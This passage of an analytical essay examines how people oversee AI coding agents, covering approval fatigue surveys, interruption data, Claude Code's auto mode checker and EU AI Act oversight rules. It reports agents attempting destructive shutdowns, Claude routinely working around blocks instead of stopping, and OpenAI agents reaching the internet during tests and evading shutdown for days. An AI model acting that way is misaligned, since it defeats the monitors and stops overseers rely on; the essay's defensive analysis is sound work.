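In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, including deleting data and reading secret files. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without looking closely. The share was only slightly lower, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions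 without a close look, compared with 43% of the others. This difference remained when Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both what they had heard and how carefully they approved actions.

Time pressure is part of the reason. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish. About 70% of the study's survey respondents said they paid more attention to important or risky work. That is sensible, but they have to be able to tell which work is risky.

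Trying to check everything can also work poorly. Faas and colleagues gave small groups 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They told participants that the university's rules required a person to check the marks and look for possible errors, and asked them to consider different ways to do this. Many participants checked the tests one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and focus on those answers, or on borderline marks.

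Approval therefore works best for a few decisions that people have time to understand. The server company could ask an engineer to approve the agent's plan for the week and any permanent deletion, but not every restart. Showing her what will change may also help. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action.

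### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users seem to be moving towards the second design by themselves. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, they did so in more than 40%. But they also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

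Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Users also interrupted mostly for reasons other than safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or correct the agent (32%), followed by Claude being slow or doing too much (17%). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that more than 90% of the time, even experienced users don't interrupt.

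The figures show that people intervene, but not how often they miss something they should have stopped. People can't decide to start paying attention again if they don't know they have stopped, and *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that in a preliminary study of 12 people, lapses in oversight often happened without the person noticing.

Watching also gets harder as agents work for longer. The typical turn in early 2026 lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% took more than 45 minutes, which is longer than people can usually stay attentive to a quiet display. Most users presumably look away and come back. That may be enough for slow, reversible failures, since an engineer who checks the invoices once a day still has nine days to correct them, but it won't stop a leak that does its damage within a minute.

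Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into three conditions: the overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. She must then be able to act, and the action must be practical at that moment. Oversight that depends on a human response fails if any one of these conditions isn't met. Knight Capital's staff received the e-mails about Power Peg but didn't notice them, while OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' message board but misjudged what it meant. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time human oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need limits on their actions to be in place before anyone switches them on.

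In practice, people combine watching with preparation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers' oversight starts when they configure an agent and plan its work, and continues while they verify the results. But only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did. If something went wrong overnight, the rest might have to rely on the agent's own account.

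### Automatic stops, with people to diagnose and restart

In the third design, an automatic rule handles the part of the response that has to be fast, and people handle the part that needs investigation and judgment. A trading pause, for example, halts trading before anyone has to identify the cause, so people don't have to act within seconds.

Claude Code's "auto mode", which Anthropic made the default for many customers in August 2026, comes fairly close. An AI model checks each action and tries to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. Inside Anthropic, it stopped an agent from shutting down about 2,000 groups of running programs and destroying training jobs using hundreds of AI chips.

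Anthropic reviewed real sessions that a safety system had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode, so careful people or safer tasks may explain some of the difference. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when customers let it run for longer. Still, the gap in the controlled experiment, 89% against 13.6%, is too large for these doubts to reverse the result. Anthropic nevertheless advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

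Whether this saves any work depends on how much time false alarms take. Suppose the server company's agents make 10,000 requests a week, ten of which are dangerous. An engineer who spends ten seconds on each request needs about 28 hours and, at the testers' rate, catches one or two of the ten. The automated check would catch about nine. If it also wrongly blocked 1% of safe requests, she would have about 100 false alarms to review, which would take 17 hours at ten minutes each. She would spend less time, and more of the dangerous requests would be caught. But if the check wrongly blocked 3% of safe requests, she would need 50 hours and might start approving them without reading.

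When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the task instead of stopping. This is often harmless, but in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude's usual mistake was to work around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic designed auto mode's check never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets externally. A cautious company would also want Claude to halt after attempting one of these, so that an engineer could find out why it tried.

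After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user to approve each action. This returns the user to a task that people did badly in the experiment. She may be more alert after three blocks than after fifty routine requests, but it would be safer to pause the agent and ask her to diagnose the problem.

A check on individual actions will also miss failures that arise from individually harmless steps. Each time the server agent shortened a log, the change would look like ordinary tidying, so the check wouldn't stop the agent from spoiling the invoices. The company also needs broader stops, such as a limit on how much data the agent may change in an hour, or a pause if the monthly bills fall sharply. Some novel failures will get past those too, and people will still have to notice them.

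None of the three designs is best for everything. The server company might have an engineer approve the few actions that nobody can undo, put automatic stops on anything that could do damage within minutes, and rely on daily checks for slow failures. Most of the human work would then be approving a few plans and, after a stop, finding out what happened.

### What does the EU require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Gaube and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system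 too much, override its output, and halt it safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

These duties don't apply yet. A November 2025 proposal by the European Commission listed 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 as the start dates for most of the high-risk rules, but the EU has since postponed them. According to the law firm VdA, the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to those built into products or used as their safety components from 2 August 2028.

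Article 14 is compatible with all three designs because it doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, which seems wise. Anthropic argues that requiring approval would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an interest in saying so, but its own data and the survey of developers support the claim. However, a stop button is of little use against a failure that is over in a minute. A provider could satisfy the article's wording with a button that nobody will press in time, unless regulators ask how long detection and shutdown take.

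An ordinary company's server agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway. The server company would have to set its own standard.

### What the third design needs

First, someone must have the authority to stop the agent without permission. Gaube and colleagues recommend writing down who can halt a system, at what threshold, and whom they should tell. When they applied their template to an AI system for hiring, they found that two people were officially responsible for oversight and each might leave a problem to the other. The server company should therefore name one engineer for each shift and promise not to blame her if a stop proves unnecessary. OpenAI goes further in its new rules, expecting staff to pause a test unless they can quickly show that the alert was false.

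The engineer also needs a shutdown that works. OpenAI took ten days after its alert to find and stop the last version of the model family behind the attack, so an untested "off" switch may reach only some of the running copies. Her company could test its switch by starting a harmless agent on a server she doesn't know about, asking her to stop everything, and timing her. The loss model could then use a measured response time instead of a guess. The test should include half-finished work, because stopping an agent while it is moving a database could do more damage than letting it finish.

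There must also be enough responders for a bad day. In *Resilience and the Ability to Anticipate*, the safety researcher David Woods argues that a resilient system constantly checks whether its capacity to adapt will be enough for what may come, and that a system that misses signs of decline is liable to collapse suddenly. So even an organisation that relies on response has to predict how much trouble it can handle, though not what the trouble will be. The server company could track how long stopped agents wait for an engineer, and hire or train more people when the waits start to grow.

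The number of spare engineers needed depends on what happens while an agent is stopped. Fifty stopped server agents can wait until morning if the servers keep running without them, but Waymo's stopped cars couldn't wait safely because they were blocking streets. Making it harmless for agents to stop may therefore be cheaper than paying for spare engineers, but it won't remove the need for them. Supervision is tiring even on normal days. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding, although most said agents had reduced their workload.

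Finally, the company needs a rule for restarting the agent. The trading pauses of August 2015 caused most of their trouble at the restart, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet again within about a day of resuming their tests. After a serious stop, the company could keep the agent off until an engineer has saved the logs, checked the backup and repaired the damage. If she has also found and fixed the cause, the agent can go back to work. Otherwise, she could restart one copy with read-only access to files and restore its other permissions one at a time. A second engineer should approve each step, because the first may have been awake since 2:40 and be eager to finish.
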